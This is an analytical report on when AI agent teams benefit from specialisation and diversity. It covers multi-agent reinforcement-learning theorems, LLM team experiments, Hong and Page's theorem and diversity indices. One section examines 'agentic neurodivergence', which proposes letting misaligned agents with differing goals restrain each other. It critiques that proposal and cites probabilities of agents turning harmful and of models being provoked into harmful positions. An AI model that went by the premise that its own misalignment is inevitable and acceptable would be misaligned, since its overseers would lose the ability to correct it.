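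An inner minimum never gives a gain, because each task then scores only what its least committed agent contributes. An outer maximum never gives one here either, because the team needs only one task done well, and identical agents can do it together. The gain is largest when each task needs only one agent and the team needs every task done.

The gain from specialising also depends on having enough agents. With two agents, three tasks, an inner maximum and an outer minimum, one agent has to cover two tasks, so the best mixed team gets 1/2. Identical agents get 1/3, so the gain is 1/6, compared with 2/3 for three agents.

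A team version of the well-known game Colonel Blotto illustrates the analysis. Several commanders distribute troops over battlefields, and the team wins a field if its combined force there is larger than the enemy's. Only the total on each field matters, so commanders with different plans have no advantage over commanders who all follow the same plan. Specialists could gain if troops from different commanders fought less well together, because concentrating one commander's troops on a field would then be better than mixing them.

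In level-based foraging, agents walk to items of food and collect an item if enough of them stand on it. Suppose six equally able agents face three items, each worth 2 and needing two agents. The team collects 2 if all six must go to the same item, 6 if they split into pairs, and nothing if they go to six different places. A team reward can therefore favour both division of labour and some duplication.

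Most rewards lie somewhere between the minimum and the maximum, so Amir and colleagues also study a *softmax* average, which has a parameter that moves it smoothly from the minimum through the mean to the maximum. With two agents, two tasks, an outer mean and the inner parameter set to 1, their lower bound on the gain is about 0.23. With the parameter at 5, it is about 0.49, close to the 0.5 for a true maximum. Specialists can therefore be worth having even when a task does not depend entirely on its most committed agent.

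### Tests with trained agents

The theorems compare the best possible teams, but training a team may not find the best behaviour. Amir and colleagues therefore trained agents with separate networks and agents with a shared network on the same rewards, and measured the gain as the difference between the two results.

The researchers began with a one-step game in which four agents allocate effort among four tasks and observe nothing, so agents that share a network cannot take different roles. They trained each team for 12 million steps and repeated this nine times for every reward. When each agent had to choose one task, the gains matched the table exactly, including its three positive entries of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. When agents could divide their effort, the two gains were 0.690 and 0.722 instead of the predicted 0.75, so the trained teams fell slightly short of the optimum.

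In Multi-goal-capture, agents move around a plane, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is to that goal compared with the others. In 2v2 Tag, two trained chasers pursue two scripted opponents through randomly placed obstacles, and a chaser earns credit for each opponent it catches. The researchers trained agents in each environment for 30 million steps, again with nine runs per reward.

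In the football exercise, one agent has to score while the other keeps a scripted defender away. The researchers added their combined score to an ordinary football reward for moving the ball towards goal and keeping the defender off it, so only part of the reward had the form that the theorems cover. They ran the exercise six times with each reward.

| Outer, inner | One-step game, divisible effort | Multi-goal-capture | 2v2 Tag | Football |
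|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum, maximum | 0.690 | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| mean, maximum | 0.722 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| minimum, mean | 0.000 | 0.01 | 1.68 | not tested |
| mean, mean | 0.000 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| minimum, minimum | −0.003 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

The columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. The results mostly match the theory. The minimum-mean reward gives a gain only in Tag. The table of predictions shows a gain for that reward only when effort is whole, as it is in Tag, where a chaser has either caught an opponent or not. In football, the last two rewards give no clear gain, which suggests that the game doesn't favour different roles under any reward.

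The gain of 0.36 for the mean-maximum reward in Tag is hard to distinguish from zero, because its standard deviation across the nine runs is 1.44. Results were also less clear in a larger game with eight chasers and three opponents. The two rewards that should have favoured mixed teams gave gains of about 1.24 and 0.11, while the gains for three comparison rewards were all negative, one of them −3.7.

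In theory the gain can't be negative, but it can be in training, because agents with separate networks take longer to learn to act alike and may still be behind when training stops. This happened in the one-step game with eight agents and eight tasks, where two rewards with a predicted gain of zero gave negative gains that moved back towards zero with longer training. A mixed team that does worse than a uniform one may therefore not have trained for long enough.

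### Searching for rewards that favour specialists

When a reward is too complicated to analyse by hand, a computer can search for versions of it that favour specialists. Amir and colleagues built an algorithm called *Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search*, or HetGPS, which trains two teams in the same simulated environment, one whose agents have separate networks and one whose agents share a network. It measures how much more reward the first team earns and calculates how small changes to the environment's settings would affect this difference. It then adjusts the settings to increase the difference, continues training both teams, and repeats. The algorithm can also reduce the difference, to look for settings under which a uniform team is good enough.

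The researchers tested the algorithm on Multi-goal-capture, letting it control how heavily the inner and outer functions weighted large or small values. Starting from plain averages, it moved the inner function towards the maximum and the outer function towards the minimum, which should give the largest gain according to the theory. It did the same with another family of functions, which raises efforts and scores to a power. It also recovered when both functions started out weighted the wrong way, though the researchers repeated that test only three times.

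HetGPS needs a simulator that lets it calculate how a small change in the settings affects the reward. A society of language-model agents usually has no such simulator. Amir and colleagues suggest trial-and-error methods for such cases but did not test them.

An outer minimum is sensible if the team needs every task done. If the team only needs as much total work as possible, a designer who switches to an outer minimum to produce specialists is in effect adding a diversity term. The specialists would then score well on the new reward but might do less total work.

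### Copies that can divide the work

A positive heterogeneity gain shows that the agents should do different things, but they needn't be different kinds of agent to do so. In Amir and colleagues' proximity-sensor experiment, described earlier, the reward had an inner maximum and an outer minimum, yet the gain from separate networks faded once agents with a shared network could detect each other. The researchers repeated the experiment only four times, but the effect was already well known.

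Language-model agents can usually send each other messages and read shared files. Six copies of the same model could therefore agree to take different parts of a project, then divide the next project differently. They would collect most of the reward for dividing the labour without any of them becoming a specialist.

An engineer who wants to know whether the reward favours lasting specialists should therefore compare them with copies that can communicate. Comparing them with copies that must all do the same thing will overstate the advantage of specialists, except where agents have to act without information about one another.

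### Work that can't be done in parallel

Another way to predict specialisation is to look at the work itself. *A Normative Account of Specialization* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that specialists outperform generalists when the environment limits how much of a task agents can do at the same time. Two cooks with two of everything can each make whole meals without getting in the other's way. If they share one stove, it may be better for one to cook while the other fetches ingredients and serves.

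*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) turns this idea into a calculation based on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a computer can finish a job by using more processors. If a fraction *f* of the job can run in parallel, and that part goes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Two generalists who can do everything in parallel work twice as fast as one. If they can do only half the work in parallel, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33. If they can do none of it in parallel, a second generalist adds no speed. The lower the speed-up, the stronger the reason to divide the steps between specialists.

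The researchers tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two agents fetch ingredients, fill pots and serve soup. They measured specialisation on a scale from 0, where both agents do the same mix of steps, to 1, where their steps don't overlap. Their first experiment covered 3,200 kitchens built from 14 layouts. They trained each pair five times and kept the run with the highest reward. Specialisation averaged 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. It also rose from 0.61 in kitchens with few narrow passages to 0.86 in those with many.

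The formula was only moderately accurate in these kitchens. The correlation between predicted speed-up and specialisation was −0.49, and a classifier based on the prediction correctly labelled 74% of pairs as specialist or generalist. About 75% of the pairs were specialists, so guessing "specialist" every time would have done about as well.

A second experiment removed the effect of kitchen size by making every kitchen five squares by five. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was right 91% of the time, while only 58% of pairs were specialists. Specialisation averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. This is much better evidence for the rule, though it comes from small kitchens with two cooks of equal ability.

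The third experiment shows that agents can specialise even when specialising isn't the best strategy. The researchers enlarged a kitchen without changing the best strategy, which for a three-onion soup was for both agents to do the same mix of work. In the version where agents could explore the added space, average specialisation rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The researchers think the agents settled for narrow roles because these were easier to learn. Specialists that emerge without a diversity term may therefore be a sign of poor training.

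The rule about parallel work is compatible with the results of Amir and colleagues, who define a task differently. In Multi-goal-capture, two goals that agents can pursue at the same time favour a mixed team, whereas two pots that agents can use at the same time favour generalists in Overcooked. Amir and colleagues treat each goal as a separate task, so agents that go to different goals count as different. The Overcooked measure is based on kinds of work, so two cooks who make the same soup in different pots count as alike. This is closer to the meaning of "specialist" in this report.

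Copies of a language-model agent can also be useful when a job splits into independent parts. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five identical agents programming jobs with 20 parts each. In the most parallel jobs, 18 parts were independent, while in the most serial ones, 16 parts depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, teams finished the parallel jobs about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, but were barely faster on the serial ones.

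Mieczkowski and colleagues did not include specialists in this test, so it can't show that specialists would have done better on the serial jobs. Fixed roles alone probably wouldn't have made a single chain much faster, because whoever does the second step still has to wait for the first. Fixed roles help more when the same chain repeats, as in Overcooked, where one cook can prepare the next soup while the other serves the previous one. Specialists could also help if they are better at their own steps, but the Overcooked formula assumes all agents are equally capable.

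### When a diversity term would be free

A heterogeneity gain of zero means that a uniform team can do as well as any other, but some mixed teams may do equally well. Under a plain sum of efforts, for instance, equally able agents get the same score however they divide the work. A diversity term could then decide between equally good teams without reducing output, so even someone who values diversity only as a tie-breaker would have a reason to include it.

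With an inner minimum and an outer maximum, the gain is also zero, but diversity sharply reduces the team's reward. Two agents who put all their effort into the same task score 1. If they take one task each, both tasks score 0 and so does the team. An engineer considering a diversity term should therefore calculate the heterogeneity gain and also compare the best uniform team with the best team that has the desired range of specialists.

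Society V is harder to defend, because its agents are not equally able and its total is lower than H's. If the reward made the three kinds depend on one another, V's total might rise above H's, and an engineer would then choose V even without a diversity term in the reward.

Amir and colleagues note that existing methods for making agents differ during training assume that the task benefits from those differences. An engineer who wants better output should first check whether this is true of their task. An engineer who values diversity as an end can use the same check to see how much output they would lose, but not to decide whether diversity is worth that loss.

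## What mixed teams gain and lose in cooperation

The theorems about dividing effort assume that all agents are equally able, but specialists usually aren't. The theorems therefore leave out a possible advantage of unequal teams, which is that a weaker agent may make progress where a stronger one is stuck. If this happens often enough, society V's total could overtake society H's.

### Hong and Page's theorem

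Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave the best-known argument that a random team can beat a team of the best performers. In their model, a problem is a finite set of solutions, each with a value, and exactly one solution has the highest value. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* compares such problems to climbing in rugged terrain, where a climber can end up on a minor peak. An agent is a rule that takes any solution and returns one at least as good, and applying the rule again to the result changes nothing.

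*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes a team whose agents work in relay. One agent searches until it is stuck, another tries to improve on the result, and the team stops when no agent can find anything better.

Hong and Page make three assumptions about the pool of agents. No agent finds the best solution from every starting point. For every solution except the best, at least one agent can find a better one. Exactly one agent has the highest average score over all starting points. They conclude that a group drawn at random from the pool will beat an equally large group made up of the top performers in a larger random sample, provided the groups and the sample are large enough.

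Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, explained the proof with a die. Suppose the pool has six agents, one for each face. Fifty throws pick a group of fifty that almost certainly includes all six, so some member can always improve on the answer where the others stopped, until the group reaches the best solution. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best agents almost certainly gives fifty copies of the single best agent. In the model, a copy can't improve on an answer where the original stopped, so fifty copies do exactly as well as one. The random group does better because one agent sometimes fails to find the best solution.

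Thompson considers the theorem trivial, since its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool succeeds and that a lone agent sometimes doesn't. She also found a mistake in the theorem, which needs the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Otherwise, one agent might move the team to a solution of equal value and another might move it back, so the team would keep switching without improving.

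Thompson objects to applying the theorem to hiring, because an employer can't pick fifty people from six applicants. An engineer can run fifty copies of one agent, so the theorem fits AI societies better than companies. But in the theorem's model, every copy after the first is useless. Thompson compares this to ten copies of a house-painting algorithm all painting the same wall. Copies of a language-model agent can agree to divide the work. Much of the advantage the theorem finds for diversity comes from assuming that copies can't do this.

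*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a reply to Thompson, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. A simple theorem can be valid and show which conditions matter. For agent societies, though, the condition about copies matters most, and it is often false. Romaniega (2023) renewed the criticism with a simpler proof of the theorem, and also accused the political theorist Hélène Landemore of misusing it.

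### Ten random searchers against the ten best

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is more informative than the theorem because the team of top performers contains ten different agents, not ten copies of one. The agents search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value. Each agent has three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. It checks the point each step size ahead in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. Of the 6,840 possible agents, ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten with the best individual scores.

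Thompson reproduced this result but doubts that diversity explains it. Hong and Page score the difference between two agents by counting the positions at which their lists disagree. The total over all pairs was 131 for one of Thompson's random teams and 120 for her ten best agents, out of a possible 135. She then built teams with the maximum score, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* is otherwise hostile to her article but calls this a valuable point.

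However, the diversity score is a poor measure of the range of step sizes in a team. It treats the agents (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6), both among Thompson's ten best, as entirely different. Each agent cycles through its list, so these two make the same steps in the same order and differ only in where they start. A team could also get the maximum score with only ten of the twenty step sizes. Counting step sizes directly shows a clearer difference, since the ten best agents Thompson lists use only ten, while the random team she lists uses nineteen. Her test therefore doesn't rule out that random teams win because they have more step sizes available, though one pair of teams from one run is only weak evidence for this.

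In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefits of diversity in problem solving to combining tools, which can achieve more together than separately, rather than to spreading risk.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when. Results from experiments with people are also mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes work by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tackled an abstract statistics problem.

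### Two mixed agents and sixteen identical ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared uniform and mixed teams of language models in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, logic, medicine and common sense. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted on an answer or debated it for four rounds. At each team size, uniform and mixed teams made the same total number of calls to the models.

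They tested four levels of diversity. At the first and lowest, every agent in a team had the same model and instructions. At the second, the agents shared a model but had different personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. At the third, the agents had different models but the same instructions, and at the fourth, both differed.

| What differs between agents | Voters needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy by vote | Debaters needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy by debate |
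|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| persona | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| model | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| model and persona | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

Two fully mixed agents did slightly better than sixteen identical ones. Teams of identical agents gained little after about four agents, while mixed teams kept improving up to about eight. Personas raised the best accuracy by about half a point when the agents shared a model, but by five or six points when their models differed.

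These results don't show that society V would beat society H, because the figures for identical agents are averages over three teams, one for each model. If the three teams had scored 55, 65 and 75, a mixture that scored 71 would beat their average of 65 but lose to copies of the best model. H consists of copies of the *best* specialist, so an engineer choosing between H and V needs to compare the mixture with the strongest uniform team. Yang and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend to larger models or longer tasks. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those a new agent society would probably use.

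Varying the personas within a team drawn from all three models raised average accuracy at every team size, but it lowered accuracy in four individual comparisons, all of them debates among two or four agents. The largest drop, from 58.7% to 50.0%, came when two agents debated questions about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy never fell this way when agents voted, which suggests that the discussion causes the problem, not the agents' separate answers.

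### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain the gains in terms of *effective channels*, the number of sources of information in a team that don't merely repeat one another. Two agents that reason almost identically make one channel, while two that take different routes to an answer make two. Let *K* be the number of channels, and let *α* be the chance that a further channel supplies any given piece of missing evidence. In their simplified model, the team's remaining uncertainty about the answer is on average at most

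(1 − *α*)^*K*

of the uncertainty it began with. If *α* is 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty, two leave 49% and four leave about 24%. Each further channel removes less than the one before. Adding copies does little because it increases the number of agents without much increasing *K*.

The formula gives a guaranteed minimum amount of information, so a mixed team may have a higher minimum without getting better results. Yang and colleagues also derive a maximum for agents working in parallel by adding up how much each call could reveal by itself. That maximum is highest when every agent is a copy of the most informative one. The argument for mixing therefore depends on how much the agents' information overlaps, which engineers have to measure for their own agents.

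The researchers estimate the number of channels without knowing the right answers. They convert each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and calculate how many separate directions the lists point in. The result ranges from 1, when all the outputs are alike, to the number of agents. On a set of school science questions, uniform voting teams scored 1.20 with 81.3% accuracy, while fully mixed teams scored 1.52 with 87.5% accuracy.

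The levels in between don't follow this pattern. Teams of agents with different personas scored 1.35 on this estimate and got 81.5% right, while teams with different models scored 1.25 but got 83.8% right. The debates showed the same reversal. A persona can easily change how an answer reads without changing what the agent knows, and the estimate doesn't separate these two effects.

The kind of diversity also matters. The researchers estimated diversity separately among agents that answered correctly and agents that answered wrongly. Accuracy was high mostly where the correct agents' reasoning was more diverse than the incorrect agents'. An agent that specializes in bad arguments would add diversity without helping the team. The researchers advise designers to look for different valid methods, such as algebra and geometry, rather than add variety by making the agents more random.

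### Errors that agents share

Basic statistics shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of extra agents. Suppose *n* equally accurate agents each estimate a number, and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match). Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, sixteen agents are worth about 1.9 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

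Copies of one agent can outperform a mixed team if that agent is accurate enough. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. But copies of an agent that errs only 8% of the time beat the three independent agents, even if the copies all make the same mistakes. Whether a mixed team wins depends on the gap in ability and how much the errors overlap, so knowing that copies think alike isn't enough to predict which team will do better.

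Huot and colleagues found some evidence about the overlap in a collection that records which questions, out of some 36,000, each of 112 open models answered correctly. When they added models to a society one at a time, always choosing the one that increased diversity the most, the gains levelled off after about nine models. In a second collection of eleven models, four captured most of the diversity.

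However, their comparison measures how much two models' correct answers overlap, which doesn't directly show whether their errors are correlated. Accurate models overlap a good deal by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would score 0.9 out of 1 for similarity even if their mistakes were unrelated. Finding out whether models share weaknesses requires checking whether they fail on the same questions more often than their error rates alone would predict.

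The levelling off still matters for the question of whether diversity is valuable for its own sake. If a handful of well-chosen models provides most of the useful variety, usefulness can justify only a handful, and someone who wants an agent society to contain fifty kinds would need another reason.

### Getting work to the right agent

In a team of identical copies, it doesn't matter which agent gets a task, whereas a team of specialists needs a person or system to assign each one. Accuracy figures may not reflect this advantage of copies.

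Huot and colleagues tested this with invented societies of perfect specialists. In one, fifteen experts each answer every question in their own subject correctly and no others, so assigning questions at random gives an accuracy of one in fifteen. The researchers tried several *routers*, programs that choose an agent for each question. Some of them chose the agent that had done best on the most similar earlier questions. These routers became more accurate as the society became more specialised, but their accuracy dropped almost to that of random choice when the researchers added typos, changed words or rewrote the questions.

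A router that used a language model to read descriptions of the agents' roles handled the altered questions much better. In the society of fifteen subject experts, its accuracy fell by less than five points on these questions, though it had been less accurate than the best similarity-based router on the original ones. In the collection of eleven real models, however, it sent an altered question to the same model as the original only about 60% of the time. This rose to 66–74% when the researchers kept only a more diverse subset of the models.

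If specialists answer every question in their own subject correctly and every other question wrongly, the society's accuracy equals the share of questions that the router sends to the right specialist. With a router that is right 70% of the time, such a society does worse than copies of a generalist that answers 75% of questions correctly. Real specialists usually know something outside their own subject, so routing errors reduce accuracy less. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp boundaries between their experts may exaggerate the problem.

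Performance also depends on which agents work next to each other. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated people solving problems in a network. Groups did best at all time scales when agents with different abilities worked side by side. In the long run, though, groups did better when agents with similar knowledge worked together, because this preserved more variety across the network. For a mathematics workspace, this suggests pairing provers with programmers while letting teams that know different literatures work apart for a while.

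Useful differences needn't be permanent, either. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* places Hong and Page's model in a wider family of models in which groups benefit from pursuing several approaches before they settle on one. Copies that explore different ideas for a week and then converge could get this benefit, but that would not satisfy someone who values lasting specialists as an end.

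### When every copy fails at once

Copies of an agent usually share its faults. Suppose H produces 60 units and V produces 54 when nothing goes wrong, and each kind of agent has an independent 10% chance of failing completely. H then has a 10% chance of producing nothing. V has only a 0.1% chance of producing nothing, and about a 97% chance of producing at least 34 units.

On average, though, H produces more, 54 units to V's 48.6. Spreading the risk makes V's output steadier without raising its average. If the collective utility is the expected total, shared failure gives no reason to prefer V. If the society runs a hospital's equipment or guards a network, and a complete stoppage would be a disaster, the utility should already count the stoppage as much worse than the loss of sixty units of ordinary work. V could then be preferable on instrumental grounds. Either way, a separate reward for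 diversity would count the protection against a stoppage twice, unless the designer also thinks that diversity has final value.

Having different kinds of agent protects a team only to the extent that they fail independently. Three agents with different instructions may run on one model and share its blind spots. Agents from three companies may depend on the same data centre. Some faults may therefore affect all three of V's kinds of agent at once.

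### Agents with different goals

Some researchers want AI agents to differ in their aims as well as their skills. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues call this *agentic neurodivergence* in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). One agent might try to bring about the best outcomes, while others follow moral rules, look for the truth or seek novelty.

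Their argument begins with the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. They infer that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will stay aligned with human interests. Since they think some misalignment is inevitable, they propose to use it by letting agents with different aims keep one another in check, without a central controller. The inference from the halting problem is open to doubt, because Turing's result doesn't prevent engineers from verifying a particular system designed to be easy to check.

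An earlier version, *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), adds the claim that if agents are independent and have unrelated objectives, the chance that they all turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But the chance that *at least one* does is 41%, compared with 10% for a single agent, so more agents make the society safer only if the harmless ones can restrain the harmful ones. The assumption of independence is also questionable, and the researchers themselves suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the models they tested responded so similarly.

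The researchers tested the idea in ten debates on ethical questions such as euthanasia and free speech. In one arrangement, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models. In the other, two open models acted as provocateurs among other open models. The open models expressed a wider range of opinions and changed them more often, which the researchers interpret as a source of resilience. The evidence for this is thin because the two arrangements had different provocateurs, and the researchers measured opinion and tone, not whether a group of agents could stop one of its members from doing damage.

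King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports that commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but that this rigidity would also make them harder to correct if they were already on the wrong course. Open models are more willing to shift, so good and bad agents can each win the other over. The researchers admit that this willingness brings risks and calls for more governance.

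### How many people should hold power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to work out how much variety in values is best among the people who shape the future after very rapid AI progress. In its models, the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1,000,000, if they differ as much as randomly chosen living people do.

One benefit comes from rare people with excellent values, called bodhisattvas in the analysis. Most powerholders may care little about distant galaxies, so a single bodhisattva could obtain many resources there in exchange for little. The main competitors are rivals, who want the same resources for an incompatible purpose. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value. Adding powerholders helps until at least one bodhisattva or rival is likely to be among them. After that, it makes the outcome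 more predictable but doesn't improve it on average.

Another benefit comes from trade. Suppose each person values a unit spent on a shared moral good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on a private project. If *N* people agree to fund the shared good, each gets *N* × *m* in value for every unit they give up, so the agreement is worthwhile once *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is one hundredth, that takes a hundred people. Powerholders who disagree may also reflect better, because they can challenge each other in ways a dictator's advisers would not dare.

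Diversity also brings conflict, makes coordination harder, and raises the chance of including a *destroyer*, someone willing and able to wreck a large part of the future. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in a million is a destroyer. Ten thousand randomly chosen powerholders have a 63% chance of including a bodhisattva and a 1% chance of including a destroyer. Among a million, a bodhisattva is almost certain, but the chance of a destroyer rises to 63%. When Forethought includes destroyers in its model, it finds that adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good.

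Forethought thinks it's fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone, and stresses that the results depend heavily on guesses about how common each type is. Its best guess is that more moral diversity would be better than these models suggest, partly because the models leave out fairness and the illegitimate ways small groups tend to seize power.

### Why evidence about skills doesn't carry over to goals

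These arguments about values don't support hiring a librarian as well as a prover. The experiments with mixed models don't support giving the two agents different aims either, because Yang and colleagues' agents were all looking for the same correct answer, and Hong and Page's agents all ranked solutions in the same way.

In the relay in Hong and Page's model, each agent may pass on only a solution at least as good as the one it received, by a standard the whole team shares. If two agents had different standards, one could make a change that it considered an improvement and the other considered a step back, and the two could keep reversing each other's changes. Thompson's correction excludes ties because they allow this kind of cycling, but agents with conflicting goals could cycle even without ties. They would need some method of bargaining or voting to stop.

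A designer can create such a conflict accidentally. If they reward the literature agent for how many papers it finds and the coding agent for how quickly the program is ready, the literature agent gains by sending papers that the coding agent has no time to read. The agents already had different skills, and the separate rewards have also given them different goals. A designer who wants a wide range of specialists to cooperate therefore has reason to vary what the agents can do while keeping a common standard for success.

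## Measuring how wide a range of specialists a society has

A designer who wants agents with a wide range of skills needs a way to measure that range. Job titles are a poor measure because the designer can give six different titles to six copies of one agent.

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, found that fields from ecology to energy policy use the word "diversity" for some mixture of three properties. *Variety* is the number of kinds, *balance* is how evenly the members divide among the kinds, and *disparity* is how different the kinds are from one another. Increasing any one of these makes a system more diverse if the other two stay the same.

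A measure of diversity that leaves out variety, balance or disparity can give absurd answers. In Stirling's example, twenty varieties of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources. Disparity also comes first in a sense, because we can't count kinds of agent until we decide how different two agents must be to count as different kinds.

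### From a count to an entropy

The simplest measure is the number of kinds of specialist. Society V scores 3 and society H scores 1. The count doesn't reflect how evenly agents are divided among the kinds, so a society of 98 provers, one programmer and one librarian also scores 3, although an agent picked at random is almost certain to be a prover.

*Shannon entropy* takes the numbers of each kind into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that belong to kind *i*, the entropy is

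*E* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain you would be about a randomly chosen agent's kind. V has an entropy of 1.58 bits and H has 0. The society with 98 provers has only 0.16.

*Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) proposed entropy as a measure of diversity in teams of robots. Researchers at the time labelled a team either homogeneous or heterogeneous, so they couldn't say that one mixed team was more diverse than another. Balch wanted a score that changes smoothly with the share of agents of each kind, and that rises with the number of kinds when all are equally common. He also wanted the score of a merged society to be calculable from the scores of its parts. Claude Shannon had already proved that entropy is the only function with these properties, apart from the choice of unit.

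Balch borrows an example from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who imagined two forests, each with a million butterflies from 100 species. In one, 990,000 butterflies belong to a single species, while in the other every species has 10,000. Both forests have the same number of species, but the second has far higher entropy, which fits the intuition that it is more diverse.

Entropy has an awkward scale, though. Sixteen equally common kinds have an entropy of 4 bits and eight have 3, so losing half the kinds lowers the score by only a quarter. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that entropies are not themselves diversities and that we should convert them into *effective numbers*. The effective number of kinds is the number of equally common, wholly distinct kinds that would give the same score. For an entropy of *E* bits, it is 2 to the power *E*. Wilson's first forest has about 1.1 effective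 species and his second has 100.

### How much rare kinds should count

Ecologists have a whole family of effective numbers, called *Hill numbers*, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. The Hill number of order *q* is

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

The effective number of kinds depends on the order *q*. At order 0, it is the count of kinds. At order 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2, it is 1/Σ *p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of kind *i*. As *q* increases toward infinity, it approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common kind.

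V scores 3 at every order because its three kinds are equally common. A society of four provers, one programmer and one librarian scores 3 at order 0, 2.38 at order 1, 2 at order 2, and 1.5 as the order goes to infinity. Order 0 suits someone who cares only whether the society has a librarian, while a higher order suits someone who wants each kind to make up a substantial part of the society.

Hill numbers are easy to interpret because pooling two collections that have the same pattern of shares but no kinds in common doubles the score (van Dam, 2019, *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*). According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), they are also the only measures that satisfy a standard list of axioms from ecology when all species are completely dissimilar.

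A Hill number counts every label as a completely distinct kind. This is a problem for agents, because six copies of the same agent with six different titles score 6 at every order.

### The similarity matrix

Leinster and Cobbold fix this in *Measuring diversity* by adding information about how alike the kinds are. Their measure uses a *similarity matrix*, a table *Z* in which the entry *Z*ᵢⱼ ranges from 0 (kinds *i* and *j* have nothing in common) to 1 (they are the same). Similarity is the same in both directions, so *Z*ᵢⱼ = *Z*ⱼᵢ.

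Let *z*ᵢ be the average similarity between kind *i* and an agent picked at random from the society, so *z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ. A kind has a high *z*ᵢ if it is common or if it resembles kinds that are common. The diversity of order *q* is then

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*))

If different kinds have nothing in common, *z*ᵢ is just *p*ᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number.

Order 2 is the easiest to work with. Pick two agents at random, allowing the same one twice, and find their average similarity. The diversity is 1 divided by that average:

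*D* = 1 / Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ

Suppose V's three kinds are algebraists, geometers and librarians. If they are completely distinct, the average similarity is 1/3 and V scores 3. If the algebraists and geometers have similarity 0.9 and the librarians have nothing in common with either, the nine entries of the matrix add up to 4.8, so the average similarity is 4.8/9 and V scores 1.875.

That is less than 2, even though algebraists and geometers differ slightly, because together they make up two thirds of the society. If they were identical, V would be 1.8, so their difference adds only 0.075.

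If six copies of one agent are each given a different title, tests will rarely show two copies behaving identically, so the similarity between any two might be 0.99. The average similarity is then (6 + 30 × 0.99)/36, or about 0.992, and the society scores about 1.01. A Hill number that counts each title as a separate kind would give the same society a score of 6.

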